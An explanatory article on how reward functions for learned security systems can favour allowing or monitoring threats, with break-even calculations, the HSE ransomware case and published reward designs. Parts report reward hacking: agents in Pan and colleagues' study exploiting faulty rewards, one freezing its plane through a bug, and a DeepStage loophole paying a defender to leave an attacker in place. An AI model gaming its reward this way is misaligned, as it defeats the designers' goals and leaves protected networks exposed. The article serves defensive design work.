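# Rewards that favour letting things through: how learned security systems come to miss threats

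## Security systems that learn what to let through

Security software must decide how to respond to activity that might be an attack, such as a connection from an unfamiliar address, a program nobody has run before, or a login at three in the morning. Most products decide by following rules that people wrote, but some newer systems learn how to decide through reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards the actions that score well. The reward function is the formula that produces the scores. The policy is the rule the system learns for choosing an action based on what it observes.

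If a reward function rewards a security system too much for letting activity continue, the system learns to let real attacks through. This fault is hard to notice because the system still scores well.

### Where such systems sit

A gateway, such as a firewall, sits between a network and the outside world and admits or blocks each connection or request as it arrives. The nearest equivalent in the research literature is the intrusion detector, which classifies traffic as hostile or harmless. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with neural networks, to security problems. Of these, 15 were on intrusion detection, 7 on defending networks and 4 on detecting malware. Many of the other papers take the attacker's side, for instance by training software to disguise malicious files.

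Network defence deals with an attacker who is already inside a network and moving from one machine to the next. Here the learner is an agent, meaning software that picks its own actions. It gets only partial information about the machines, and it can scan a machine, deny access to it or restore it. Researchers almost always train these agents in simulators, because the agents learn from their mistakes, and those mistakes could do harm on a working network. MiniCAGE, a simulator that McFadden and colleagues used, has 13 machines, and the defender's job is to keep the attacker away from one critical server.

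Models are also trained to triage, or sort, alerts. Detection tools in a large organisation raise more alerts than the staff can read, which is why Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, trained a model to do the first sort. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published infrastructure, which generated 415,040 logged events a day. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of the attacks hidden in these events but also raised 4,640 false positives a day, far more than the ten that Canale assumes analysts can tolerate.

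A triage model in Canale's set-up receives an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and some context about the people and machines involved. It returns a verdict and a confidence. If the verdict is "benign" and the confidence is 0.7 or more, the alert closes and no analyst sees it. A language model in this role removed 90% of the false positives it received, but it also erased between 31% and 44% of the attacks. One attack often raises several alerts, so closing one of them does not necessarily erase the attack. Canale counts an attack as erased only if the tools had detected it but no alert for it reaches an analyst.

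### Allow, monitor, review, block

Netskope's *Policy Actions*, a product manual, describes the actions a gateway can take on traffic to AI services. "Allow" permits the traffic and ends the checking. "Monitor" logs the activity and passes the request on to the next rule. "Block" terminates the connection and drops the traffic, and "replace" does the same but sends back a message. If no rule matches, the gateway allows the traffic by default, so a request that matches only monitor rules goes through. Netskope's gateway follows written rules, but a learned one would choose from much the same actions.

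Triage adds a further option, review, which sends the alert to a human analyst instead of deciding it automatically. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* describes a model, trained partly by reinforcement learning on real detections, that labels each detection a true or false positive and gives its confidence in the label. A security team can then close the confident false positives automatically and move the confident true positives to the front of the analysts' queue. At the reported confidence level, the model identified 64.8% of the false positives in a test set with 98% precision, so about 2% of the alerts closed this way would have been real threats. That may well be a good trade for an overloaded team, but closing an alert is a permissive action, like allowing or monitoring, because it lets the activity continue.

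Monitoring stops nothing unless someone reads the record and acts on it in time. People misjudge it because it looks like a defence. Wazuh's *From monitor to enforce*, the manual for a product that inspects what employees send to AI tools, states that in monitor mode a secret key typed into a prompt "reaches the provider as typed". A fresh installation starts in that mode. Wazuh's reason is that "blocking legitimate work is as costly as missing an attack", so customers should first watch their own traffic, then tune the rules, and only then enforce them.

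The manual also describes a counter of the interactions that the rules would have blocked in the past 24 hours, which is sensible to check before switching to enforcement. Under the default rules, however, the counter always reads zero because those rules at most log an interaction, so an operator would be wrong to take the zero as good news.

### A detection that nobody acted on

The 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) shows that monitoring is of little use without a response. The HSE runs the country's public health services and had more than 70,000 devices. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned, describes the sequence of events.

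On 18 March a member of staff opened a malicious spreadsheet sent by email, which gave the attacker access to a first workstation. On 31 March the antivirus software on that workstation detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups commonly use, but did not block them because it was in monitor mode. The attacker then did little of note until 7 May, when the antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike again on six servers. The HSE had set the software to monitor only on the servers too, and nobody watched its alerts around the clock.

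The HSE did not notice the server alerts until its security supplier pointed them out by email on 12 and 13 May. The second email listed unhandled threats on at least 16 systems. The security team responded by running scans and asking for the servers to be restarted. The attacker launched the ransomware at about 1 a.m. on 14 May. The HSE's management estimated that 80% of the IT environment was encrypted, and recovery took more than four months. *Lessons Learned from the HSE Cyber Attack* (2022), a briefing from the US Department of Health and Human Services, ranked it as the largest known attack on a health service's computer systems.

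Two other organisations on the same health network saw signs of the same attacker that week and acted on them. One hospital brought in outside investigators and reset 4,500 passwords. Ireland's Department of Health installed stronger security software on most of its machines. Neither suffered the widespread encryption that hit the HSE, and PwC judged that the HSE would probably have avoided it too if it had responded the same way.

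People configured the monitor setting; no machine learning was involved. That setting wasn't the only failing, since PwC found high-risk gaps in 25 of the 28 controls it considers most effective against this kind of attack. PwC also regards antivirus software alone as insufficient, so blocking mode might only have slowed the attacker down. Still, the record was available for six weeks. A learned policy that chooses "monitor" produces the same kind of record, and its usefulness depends on the same people having time to read it.

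### How a system learns from reward

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. At each step, the system receives an observation, such as a list of machines that show signs of compromise, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the next observation. Over many thousands of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the system's policy to increase the expected total reward.

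Someone has to choose the rewards and penalties used to train a security agent. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from a workshop of 25 specialists, gives a typical example for a network-defence agent: −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring a machine, and +0.1 for making no intervention. Restoring a machine carries a penalty because it interrupts whoever is using it. The +0.1 gives the agent a small reward each time it leaves things alone.

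Rewards that come later usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ and set somewhere between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. The quantity that the policy learns to maximise is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ the reward for the next one, and so on. For security this matters more than it may seem, because attackers can wait. In the Irish case 44 days passed between the first antivirus detection and the ransomware. Take an agent that makes one decision a day with γ = 0.9. On the day of the detection, a loss 44 days ahead counts for 0.9⁴⁴ of its full size, which is just under 1%. With γ = 0.99 it counts for about 64%. The two agents could have identical penalties for a successful attack and still learn to treat that first detection very differently.

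The length of a training episode has a similar effect. Many simulators divide training into episodes of a fixed number of steps, and Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent cannot learn about consequences that fall after the episode ends. If each step were a day and each episode lasted 30 steps, the ransomware would never have appeared in training.

Only some security decisions affect later ones. In defending a network, restoring a machine today changes what the attacker can do tomorrow. But when a system sorts unrelated alerts, closing one has no effect on what the next contains. Learning to make independent decisions like these is called a contextual bandit problem. McFadden and colleagues recommend treating independent detection decisions this way, because a system that treats them as a sequence can learn connections between them that do not exist.

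Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, followed that approach. They tested a triage policy with four possible actions, including escalating an alert and containing the threat, on 74,909 alerts from an Indonesian telecommunications operator whose analysts had already judged each one. They set γ to zero, so that only the immediate reward counted. This makes the policy simpler to train and check, but the immediate reward must already include any later harm from a missed attack, or that harm will not affect what the policy learns.

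### The four outcomes

Whatever the menu of actions, each decision ends in one of four ways.

| | Let through (allowed, monitored or closed as benign) | Stopped (blocked, or escalated to an analyst) |
|---|---|---|
| **Real attack** | Missed threat (false negative) | Caught |
| **Harmless activity** | Correctly left alone | False alarm (false positive) |

Triage teams call any harmless alert a "false positive", because the detection tool was wrong to raise it. This causes confusion, because a triage model that closes such an alert has made the right decision. The triage model raises a false alarm only when it passes on a harmless alert.

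A security system can fail badly either by missing threats or by acting when it shouldn't. *OpenSec* (2026) examines the second, less familiar failure by testing incident-response agents, which are models with the authority to cut machines off by themselves. It starts from the premise that accuracy is a poor measure of restraint, since a model could classify 94% of alerts correctly and still take containment action on 97% of them. Such a model would miss very few threats, but its constant interventions would make it intolerable to work with.

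People can also judge a system on only some of the four boxes without meaning to. Ghifiardi and Rachman's main measure is the share of escalated alerts that turn out to be harmless, which reflects how much analyst time is wasted but not how many threats are missed. One of their comparison methods, an anomaly detector that does not learn from reward, selected 10,487 alerts, of which only 4.1% were harmless, well within their strictest limit of 10%. Those alerts contained roughly a quarter of the real threats in the data, though a queue of that length could have held at most 28%. About 27,000 threats were left outside the queue, but the 4.1% would have been the same if only ten had been.

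### Where the fault lies

Training pushes a system towards whatever earns the most reward. If the reward weights favour letting things through even when an attack is a real possibility, a policy that lets attacks through is the correct solution to the training problem, and more training on the same reward will only bring the system closer to it. Every such reward function implies a break-even probability of attack, below which a permissive action earns more reward. The designer may never have worked it out, having chosen the weights mainly to spare users and analysts from interruptions. The error is therefore in the reward weights, and the score may not reveal it because it is calculated from those same weights. McFadden and colleagues give an example from the opposite extreme, in which a network-defence policy that locks every account can earn a high reward and be of no use to anyone. Hicks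 and colleagues point out that average reward shows only how well an agent has optimised its reward function, so someone has to count the compromised machines to find out whether it defends the network.

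## Calculating when a reward makes letting a threat through pay

Suppose a security system can only let activity through or stop it. Its reward function then needs four numbers, one for each action on harmless activity and one for each action on an attack. Here is an invented set.

| | Let through | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless activity** | +1 | −1 |
| **Attack** | −5 | +1 |

The penalty for missing an attack is five times the penalty for a false alarm, which sounds strict. What the system will actually do depends on how likely the activity is to be an attack. Call that probability p. The average reward for each action is then

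let through: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−5) = 1 − 6p

stop: (1 − p) × (−1) + p × 1 = 2p − 1

If p is 0.1, letting the activity through earns 0.4 on average and stopping it earns −0.8. If p is 0.5, letting it through earns −2 and stopping it earns 0. The two actions earn the same at p = 0.25, so a system that has learned this reward perfectly will let through activity that has a 24% chance of being an attack.

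The general formula needs only two quantities. Let g be what letting harmless activity through earns over stopping it, and let h be what stopping an attack earns over letting it through. A system that lets activity through gains g with probability 1 − p and loses h with probability p. That pays if (1 − p)g is larger than ph, which is the same as saying

p < g / (g + h)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. In the example, g is 1 − (−1) = 2 and h is 1 − (−5) = 6, which gives 2/8, or 0.25. Both g and h must be positive for the formula to make sense. If a design mistake makes h negative, letting activity through brings the higher reward even when the system assigns a probability of 1 to an attack.

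This applies even if a trained policy doesn't calculate p. The share of attacks among training cases that look alike to the system serves as p. If 20% of the logins in such a group were attacks, letting them all through earns −0.2 per login and stopping them all earns −0.6, so training pushes the policy towards letting them through.

### An older result about classifiers

The formula comes from decision theory and is older than security systems trained by reward. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked it out for classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, when some mistakes are worse than others. Elkan started from the idea that the best action can be one that suits the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

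Many later papers use a shorter version of the formula. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives it as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. This version holds only if correct decisions receive zero reward. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) had already applied the underlying rule to network attacks.

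Elkan also showed that multiplying every number in the table by the same positive amount, or adding the same amount to every number, changes no decision. A penalty of −5 therefore matters only relative to the other numbers. If a designer raises it to −50 and multiplies everything else by ten as well, the ideal policy does not change. Adding a constant to one row also leaves the policy unchanged. If both actions earn an extra point on harmless activity, the system scores higher on every harmless case, but g and h stay the same and so does its behaviour.

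The break-even probability should depend on what is at stake. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20, because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. For a $100 payment, g is $22 and h is $120, so the bank should approve if the chance of fraud is below about 15%. For a $1,000 payment, g is $40 and h is $1,020, and that threshold drops to just under 4%.

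If a security reward gives every missed attack the same penalty, the break-even point is the same for a printer in a meeting room as for the server that stores everyone's passwords.

### A reward for sorting alerts

Canale published the full reward used to train a small language model to triage alerts. The model could give three verdicts.

| | Close as benign | Send to review | Call malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
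| **Harmless alert** | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Attack** | −1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Closing a harmless alert earns the model 1 more than reviewing it, so g = 1. Reviewing an attack earns 1.5 more than closing it, so h = 1.5. The break-even probability of an attack is therefore 1/2.5, or 0.4, as Canale also calculated. If four in every eleven alerts of some kind were real attacks, which is 36%, the model would still earn more reward by closing all of them than by reviewing them.

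The third verdict doesn't change that figure, but it sets an upper limit on when review is the best choice. Calling an alert malicious earns 1.5p − 0.5 on average, while reviewing it earns 0.5p, and the two are equal at p = 0.5. Review therefore earns the most only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5. If an alert has a 35% chance of being an attack, the model earns 0.3 on average for closing it and 0.175 for sending it to a person, even though most people would expect a "needs review" option to collect doubtful cases like this one.

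Changing either of two numbers in the table could widen that band at the lower end. Changing the penalty for closing an attack from −1 to −5 raises h to 5.5 and lowers the break-even to 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Canale tried this, with mixed results in training. Raising the partial credit for reviewing an attack from +0.5 to +1 would lower the break-even to 0.33, but review would then earn at least as much as the "malicious" verdict at every probability. Elkan describes this situation as dominance, and a policy can maximise reward without ever choosing the dominated option.

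Canale's reward has two more terms, which score the evidence the model cites. One subtracts the share of cited events that do not appear in the alert, and the other adds half the share that belong to the attack. Canale leaves both terms out of the break-even calculation, which is fair as long as the model cites the same events whatever its verdict, because the terms then add the same amount to all three options.

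### A reward for detecting ransomware

In *SA-DRL*, Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026) set out to penalise missed threats more heavily. They ran 2,000 Windows programs, half of them ransomware, in an isolated test environment and recorded what each one did. They then trained agents to label the programs, using two rewards. The first gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a mistake, so g and h were both 2 and the break-even was 0.5. The second reward is shown below.

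| | Call it benign | Call it ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless program** | +1 | −0.5 |
| **Ransomware** | −2 | +1 |

Ferdous and colleagues describe this as a 4 to 1 ratio, because the penalty for a miss is four times the penalty for a false alarm. Correct answers earn +1 here, so the full version of the formula applies. With g = 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5 and h = 1 − (−2) = 3, the break-even is 1.5/4.5, or 0.33. The short version would wrongly give 0.2. Ferdous and colleagues also subtract the penalties from the reward for a correct answer and report an effective ratio of 2 to 1, but everywhere else they describe the reward as 4 to 1.

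So the second reward is less permissive than the first, and the agents trained on it did miss less ransomware. But the break-even point moved only about half as far as you would expect from the penalties. Lowering it to 0.2 while keeping the +1 would require a penalty of −5 for a miss.

A reward for correct answers always has this effect. It adds the same amount to g and h, which brings their ratio closer to 1 and the break-even closer to 0.5. If correct answers earned +10 with the penalties unchanged, g would be 10.5 and h would be 12, and the agent would do best by letting through anything with less than a 47% chance of being ransomware. A designer could easily add such a bonus to encourage accuracy without realising that it almost cancels the effect of the penalties.

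Elkan recommends measuring every outcome as a gain or loss from one fixed starting point, the state of things just before the decision, which helps to avoid this. A harmless program that keeps running and ransomware that is stopped before it does damage both leave that state unchanged, so both should earn 0. That leaves −0.5 for a false alarm and −2 for a miss, so the break-even is 0.2 after all. The +1 rewards the agent for being right, which does not in itself benefit the organisation it protects.

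Ferdous and colleagues gave the conventional classifiers in the same study a weight of 5 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, with no bonus for correct answers, which implies a break-even of 1/6. The break-evens for the 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 ratios differ by a factor of two, even though the ratios are similar.

Neither ratio is close to the real costs. Ferdous and colleagues cite an average of $1.53 million to recover from a ransomware attack, and they call their own ratio deliberately conservative, partly because very large penalties can make training unstable. Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm costs $100 of an analyst's time. The break-even probability of a threat would then be about 1 in 15,000. A system that stopped everything above that probability would interrupt a great deal of ordinary work, and a false alarm would soon cost more than $100 because the analysts would have no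 time left for anything else. The right value of g depends partly on how many false alarms the system already raises, which a fixed table of rewards can't represent.

### Monitoring as a third action

The same method works when there are more actions than kinds of activity. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) gives the general rule, which is to calculate the expected cost of every available decision and choose the one with the lowest. Here is the invented example again, with a column added for monitoring.

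| | Allow | Monitor | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless activity** | +1 | +0.8 | −1 |
| **Attack** | −5 | −1 | +1 |

Monitoring harmless activity earns slightly less than allowing it, because recording takes storage and somebody's attention. Monitoring an attack is much better than allowing it, on the theory that someone will read the record and step in. The average rewards are

allow: 1 − 6p

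monitor: 0.8(1 − p) − p = 0.8 − 1.8p

block: 2p − 1

Allowing gives the highest expected reward when p is below 0.2/4.2, or just under 0.05. Monitoring is best from there up to p = 1.8/3.8, or about 0.47, and blocking is best above that. Without monitoring, the system would start to block at p = 0.25. Adding monitoring nearly doubles that threshold, even though the rewards for allowing and blocking stay the same.

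This may be sensible, but that depends on the −1. If monitoring works, it is better to watch activity that has a 40% chance of being an attack than to interrupt it, since most of the time it will be harmless.

That number contains a prediction about people. A monitored attack ends in one of two ways. Either someone stops it in time, which is about as good as blocking it and worth +1, or nobody does, which is as bad as allowing it and worth −5. If the share stopped in time is s, the average is

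s × 1 + (1 − s) × (−5) = 6s − 5

For this to equal −1, s must be 2/3. The designer who chose −1 assumed, perhaps unknowingly, that analysts stop two out of three monitored attacks before they do damage, which is optimistic for a team that can't read all its alerts.

Suppose the true share of monitored attacks that someone stops is one in six. The right reward for monitoring an attack is 6/6 − 5 = −4, and the average reward for monitoring becomes 0.8 − 4.8p. The system should start blocking at p = 1.8/6.8, or about 0.26, but it has learned to start at 0.47. Between those values it monitors activity it should block, so it wrongly lets through every threat in that range, and nobody will stop five out of six of them.

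Take activity with p = 0.4. According to the reward function,

allow: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4

monitor: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.08

block: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2

The system monitors and scores slightly above zero for it. With the correct value of −4, monitoring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1.12, which is far worse than blocking and not much better than doing nothing.

Of 1,000 such cases, 400 would be attacks and 600 harmless. The designer who wrote −1 expected analysts to stop about 267 of the monitored attacks and miss 133, but they actually stop 67 and miss 333. The reward function gives the system 80 points for the batch, while the real result is −1,120. Blocking all 1,000 would have missed no attacks and scored −200. It would also have interrupted 600 pieces of legitimate activity, so a designer might be tempted to believe that monitoring works.

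The reward function gives the system a fixed −1 for every monitored attack, whether or not anybody stopped it, so the true share never enters the calculation. The correct boundaries depend on that share as follows, with everything else in the example unchanged.

| Monitored attacks stopped in time | Correct reward for monitoring an attack | Monitoring pays best from | Blocking pays best from |
|---|---|---|---|
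| 9 in 10 | +0.4 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 2 in 3 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 6 | −4 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1 in 10 | −4.4 | never | 0.25 |

If analysts stop one monitored attack in ten or fewer, monitoring is not the best choice at any attack probability. A designer can also undervalue monitoring. If the designer writes −1 for a team that stops nine in ten, the system will block everything with an attack probability between 0.47 and 0.75, when monitoring would have been enough.

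An organisation can estimate this share from its own records by counting how many past attacks appeared in monitored activity and how many of those were stopped before they did harm. The count will be small and the estimate rough, but it is still likely to be better than a number chosen because it lay between the other two.

### What the formula assumes

The calculation treats p as known, but in practice it seldom is. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a cost-based threshold needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance turn out positive. Scores that only rank cases correctly are not enough, and Canale's detection tools produce risk scores of this kind. The language models trained in the same study state a confidence of 0.9 on every answer. Nobody can tell what probability those models act on, so Canale treats the idea that they learned the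 0.4 break-even as only a hypothesis.

Errors in p do the most harm with unfamiliar attacks. Suppose a new kind of attack produces alerts with a true p of 0.6, but the model estimates 0.3. At that estimate, closing the alerts has the higher expected reward under Canale's original reward, but not with the penalty of −5, which lowers the break-even to 0.15. A lower break-even means the model can underestimate p by more without closing real threats, but it also leaves more harmless alerts in the queue.

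The probability also depends on how common attacks are, which is often different in training. Elkan gives a formula to correct for this. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack. When attacks become more or less common, the odds for each case change by the same factor as the overall odds, as long as attacks and harmless activity each look the same as before.

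Half of the programs in the ransomware study were ransomware. If the real figure were 1%, a program whose chance of being ransomware was exactly the break-even of 0.33 in training would have only a 0.5% chance in use, and the detector would raise far more false alarms than its reward justifies. A system that learned the first invented reward, with its break-even of 0.25, while 1% of activity was hostile would miss more attacks if that share rose to 10% during an attack campaign. Activity that used to have a 24% chance of being an attack would then have a 78% chance, and the system would still let it through.

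Correcting for the rarity of intrusions twice is as bad as not correcting for it. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) works through a case in which a false alarm takes one minute of an analyst's time, a missed intrusion causes ten minutes of downtime and 1% of events are incidents. The detector raises an alert only if the probability of an intrusion is above 0.91, but Elkan's formula gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.09. The detector's probability already allows for how rare incidents are, and the higher threshold appears to come from applying the 1% again, since 0.99/(0.99 + 0.01 × 10) is 0.91. If so, the detector would ignore an event that had a 90% chance of being an intrusion, even though a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The mistake is easy to make because 0.91 would be the right threshold for a score from a model trained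 on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events.

The formula also treats each decision as independent. This holds by design in the ransomware study, because the agent's answer doesn't affect which program comes next, so future rewards are the same for either answer and cancel out. Canale's alerts are less independent, because one attack can raise several of them. If an attack raises three alerts, each with a 40% chance of being closed, the model closes all three about 6% of the time when its mistakes are unrelated, but 40% of the time when they always occur together. The reward is −1 per closed alert in both cases, whether or not all of the attack's alerts were closed.

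When decisions affect what happens later, g and h have to include the later rewards, so the break-even depends on the discount factor. For example, the −5 in the first invented table could arrive after 44 days, the delay in the Irish attack, with no second chance for the agent in between. If the agent makes one decision a day and γ = 0.9, the −5 is discounted to about −0.05, h falls from 6 to 1.05, and the break-even rises from 0.25 to 0.66. With γ = 0.99, the break-even is 0.32.

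Finally, the formula treats p as fixed while the system learns. Attackers can change p, because once they find out what the system lets through, they have a reason to make their next attack look like that.

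## How reward functions come to favour letting things through

A high break-even probability tends to be an unintended result of choices that each look reasonable on their own, such as penalising disruption or learning from complaints. Published reward functions show how this happens, and a designer can spot most of the causes in a reward specification before training.

### Wrong weights and loopholes

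Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out an early systematic study of faulty rewards, outside the field of security. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on the faulty rewards, then scored the agents on the intended ones.

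They sorted the faults into three classes. In "misweighting", the reward covers the right considerations but weights them wrongly, for instance by penalising hard acceleration too little compared with commuting time. In an "ontological" fault, the reward measures a different quantity, such as average speed in place of commuting time. In a "scope" fault, it measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as traffic on the highways but not on local streets.

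The intended score dropped under five of the nine rewards. Only one of the four rewards with wrong weights lowered it, compared with three of the four with wrong quantities and the only one with a scope fault. Wrong weights therefore seemed to be the mildest fault, but four examples are very few. A wrong weight does harm whenever it changes which action earns the most reward in cases that actually arise, and attackers who try to look harmless create such cases.

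Larger models tended to score higher on the faulty reward and lower on the intended one. In the traffic task, small models learned to merge onto the highway, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, which kept the average speed high but left the passengers stuck.

When the weights in a reward function are wrong, the agent makes the trade-off that the designer wrote down, and changing the weights corrects it. A loophole is different because it lets the agent raise its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Some of the Atari agents, which were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level. Changing the weights on survival and shooting would not have helped, because a frozen plane does well on both.

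A security reward can have a loophole too. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepStage*, trained a defender for a test network of six machines. Every five minutes it estimates how far an attack has got, on a scale from 0 for normal operation to 6 for exfiltration, when the attacker copies data out. It then picks one of 29 actions. The reward for each step is

αS − 0.1βC

where S is 1 if the attacker falls back to an earlier stage, 0.5 if the stage stays the same and 0 if the attacker advances. C is the cost of the action, between 0 and 1, and the weights α and β depend on the stage.

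Exfiltration is the last stage, so an attacker who has reached it can't advance, and S never drops below 0.5. Since α is 2.0 at this stage, the defender earns about 1.0 per step for leaving the attacker in place. On a clean network α is 0.3, and the defender earns 0.15 per step. If restoring a machine expels the attacker at once, the defender earns about 1.8 for that step and 0.15 for each step after it. Over 50 steps, the defender would earn about 50 by leaving the attacker in place, compared with about 9 by restoring the machine.

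The trained agent doesn't seem to have found this loophole, since it kept attackers out of the critical stages in 84.7% of attack episodes. A stronger agent trained on the same reward might find it, given what Pan and colleagues saw with larger models.

### A charge for disruption

Nyberg and Johnson (2023), in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, point out that a defender with no penalty for disruption could maximise its reward by shutting off access to the whole system immediately. They therefore penalise their simulated defender for each defence it switches on. Some such penalty is necessary, but the reward favours letting things through if the penalty is too large or is largest at the wrong time.

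Phan and colleagues write that β typically falls in later stages, so the penalty for containment would be largest when an attack is just beginning. Isolating a machine from the network has a cost of 0.8, while turning up its logging has a cost of 0.05. Isolation reduces the reward by 0.075β more than extra logging does, and holding the attacker at the same stage yields 0.5α more than letting the attacker advance. On immediate reward alone, isolation is the better choice only if it raises the chance of holding the attacker by more than 0.15β/α.

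However, the β values that Phan and colleagues print rise from 0 to 2.0, the opposite of the order that the text describes. The table shows the improvement that isolation must bring with the values in each order.

| Stage of attack | Printed values | Values in the described order |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 15 points | 48 points |
| Initial compromise | 13 points | 24 points |
| Privilege escalation | 15 points | 15 points |
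| Lateral movement (spreading to other machines) | 15 points | 8 points |
| Command and control | 16 points | 5 points |

The printed values keep the trade-off almost the same at every stage. A designer who followed the text instead would build a defender that mostly just watches during the early stages, when containment could prevent the most harm.

A higher penalty for intervening early counts the ambiguity of early signs twice, because the agent already receives a probability for each stage. That ambiguity is the usual argument for early leniency. Isolating a machine inconveniences its user just as much during reconnaissance as during exfiltration.

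In Alam, Das and colleagues' *RESTRAIN* (2025), leniency is an explicit part of the reward. The system protects a smart home from an attacker who sends fake sensor readings to trigger real actions. If the owner has set a rule for fires, for example, a false report of 120°F could unlock the front door. At each step the defender either assesses the situation, which lets activity continue, or blocks. The rewards are

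assess: a − 0.01 log(σk) + λσ

block: b − σ − log(n)

Here λ is the attacker's progress towards the goal, from 0 to 1, and σ = 1 − λ is the defender's leniency. k is the number of assessments in a row, n is the number of blocks so far, and a and b are base rewards for the two actions.

If a and b are equal, a first block earns about 1 less reward than an assessment when the attacker is a tenth of the way to the goal. The gap narrows to 0.76 at the halfway point and 0.21 at nine-tenths, but assessing earns more at every point. The penalty for blocking also grows with use. With natural logarithms, the tenth block carries an extra penalty of 2.3, compared with 0.02 for the tenth assessment in a row. Neither formula has a separate penalty for the attacker reaching the goal.

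Whether the defender blocks in time therefore depends on the base rewards and on what it learns about later steps. In simulation it learned to block, and after about 110 of the 350 training episodes the attacker no longer got past the halfway point. The leniency did no visible harm there, but it could easily have done so with a different pair of base rewards.

A penalty for blocking or containing is a warning sign in a reward specification if there is no matching penalty for leaving an attacker in place. It is especially suspect if it grows with each use, or if a multiplier makes it largest at the start of an attack.

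### Harm that arrives late

Heavy discounting can lead an agent to let attacks through when the damage comes late. For example, an agent might lose 1 point of reward immediately for blocking, and 100 points 50 steps later if an attack succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as only about 0.5 points, so the agent earns more reward by not blocking, even when an attack is certain. With a factor of 0.99, the loss counts as about 60 points, and blocking earns more reward once the probability of an attack exceeds about 1.7%.

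That calculation assumes the agent has only one chance to block. If it can wait, discounting favours delay, because a penalty of 1 for blocking counts as only 0.99 if the agent blocks one step later. An agent that knows when the damage will come does best by blocking at the last possible moment. It can learn that moment by training against a simulated attacker that follows a script, but real attackers don't follow a script.

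DeepStage and RESTRAIN both use a discount factor of 0.99, but how heavily that discounts later losses depends on the length of a step. DeepStage's steps last five minutes, so a loss one day ahead is 288 steps away and counts for less than 6% of its size. A loss one week ahead counts for less than two billionths. DeepStage's training episodes last four to eight hours. The scripted attacks finished within that time, so the agent saw how they ended, but a patient intruder would take far longer.

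*CORTEX* (2025), a paper on alert triage, cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. With five-minute steps, the discount factor would have to be about 0.99999 for a loss 241 days ahead to keep half its weight.

A higher discount factor doesn't help if the reward function penalises a defence at every step but a loss only once, as Nyberg and Johnson's does. They set the penalty for a lost target high enough to outweigh the penalties for a defence that stays on from the first step. This worked in episodes that averaged about 13 steps or fewer for the trained agent, but on a network that runs indefinitely, the defence penalties keep adding up. With a discount factor of 0.99, a defence penalised by 1 per step for ever has a total penalty of 100, while the loss of 100 that it would prevent 50 steps from now counts as only about 60, so the agent would score higher by accepting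 the loss.

A designer should be wary of any specification that gives a discount factor without a step length. With the step length, the designer can convert the longest plausible delay between a break-in and the damage into steps, then calculate how much of the penalty remains after discounting. The designer can also check whether the damage keeps reducing the agent's reward for as long as the defence would have.

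### Attacks that are rare

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only one in 10,000 of them (0.01%) corresponded to a true attack.

The first invented reward gives +1 for every correct decision, −1 for a false alarm and −5 for a miss. Over a million such alerts, a perfect policy would score 1,000,000. A policy that allows everything would gain 999,900 on the harmless alerts and lose 500 on the attacks, so it would score 999,400, or 99.94% of the maximum.

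A detector that catches all 100 attacks and wrongly stops only one harmless alert in a thousand raises about 1,000 false alarms. Each false alarm scores 2 points less than a correct decision, so the detector's total is about 998,000, which is lower than the score with no detector at all. It would have to raise fewer than 300 false alarms to score higher.

The break-even probability is still 0.25 even though attacks are rare. The system breaks even if it stops 300 harmless alerts and 100 attacks, because a quarter of the alerts it stops are attacks. But only 600 of the million points now depend on what happens to the attacks, so a designer who watches the average reward will hardly notice if the system misses them all.

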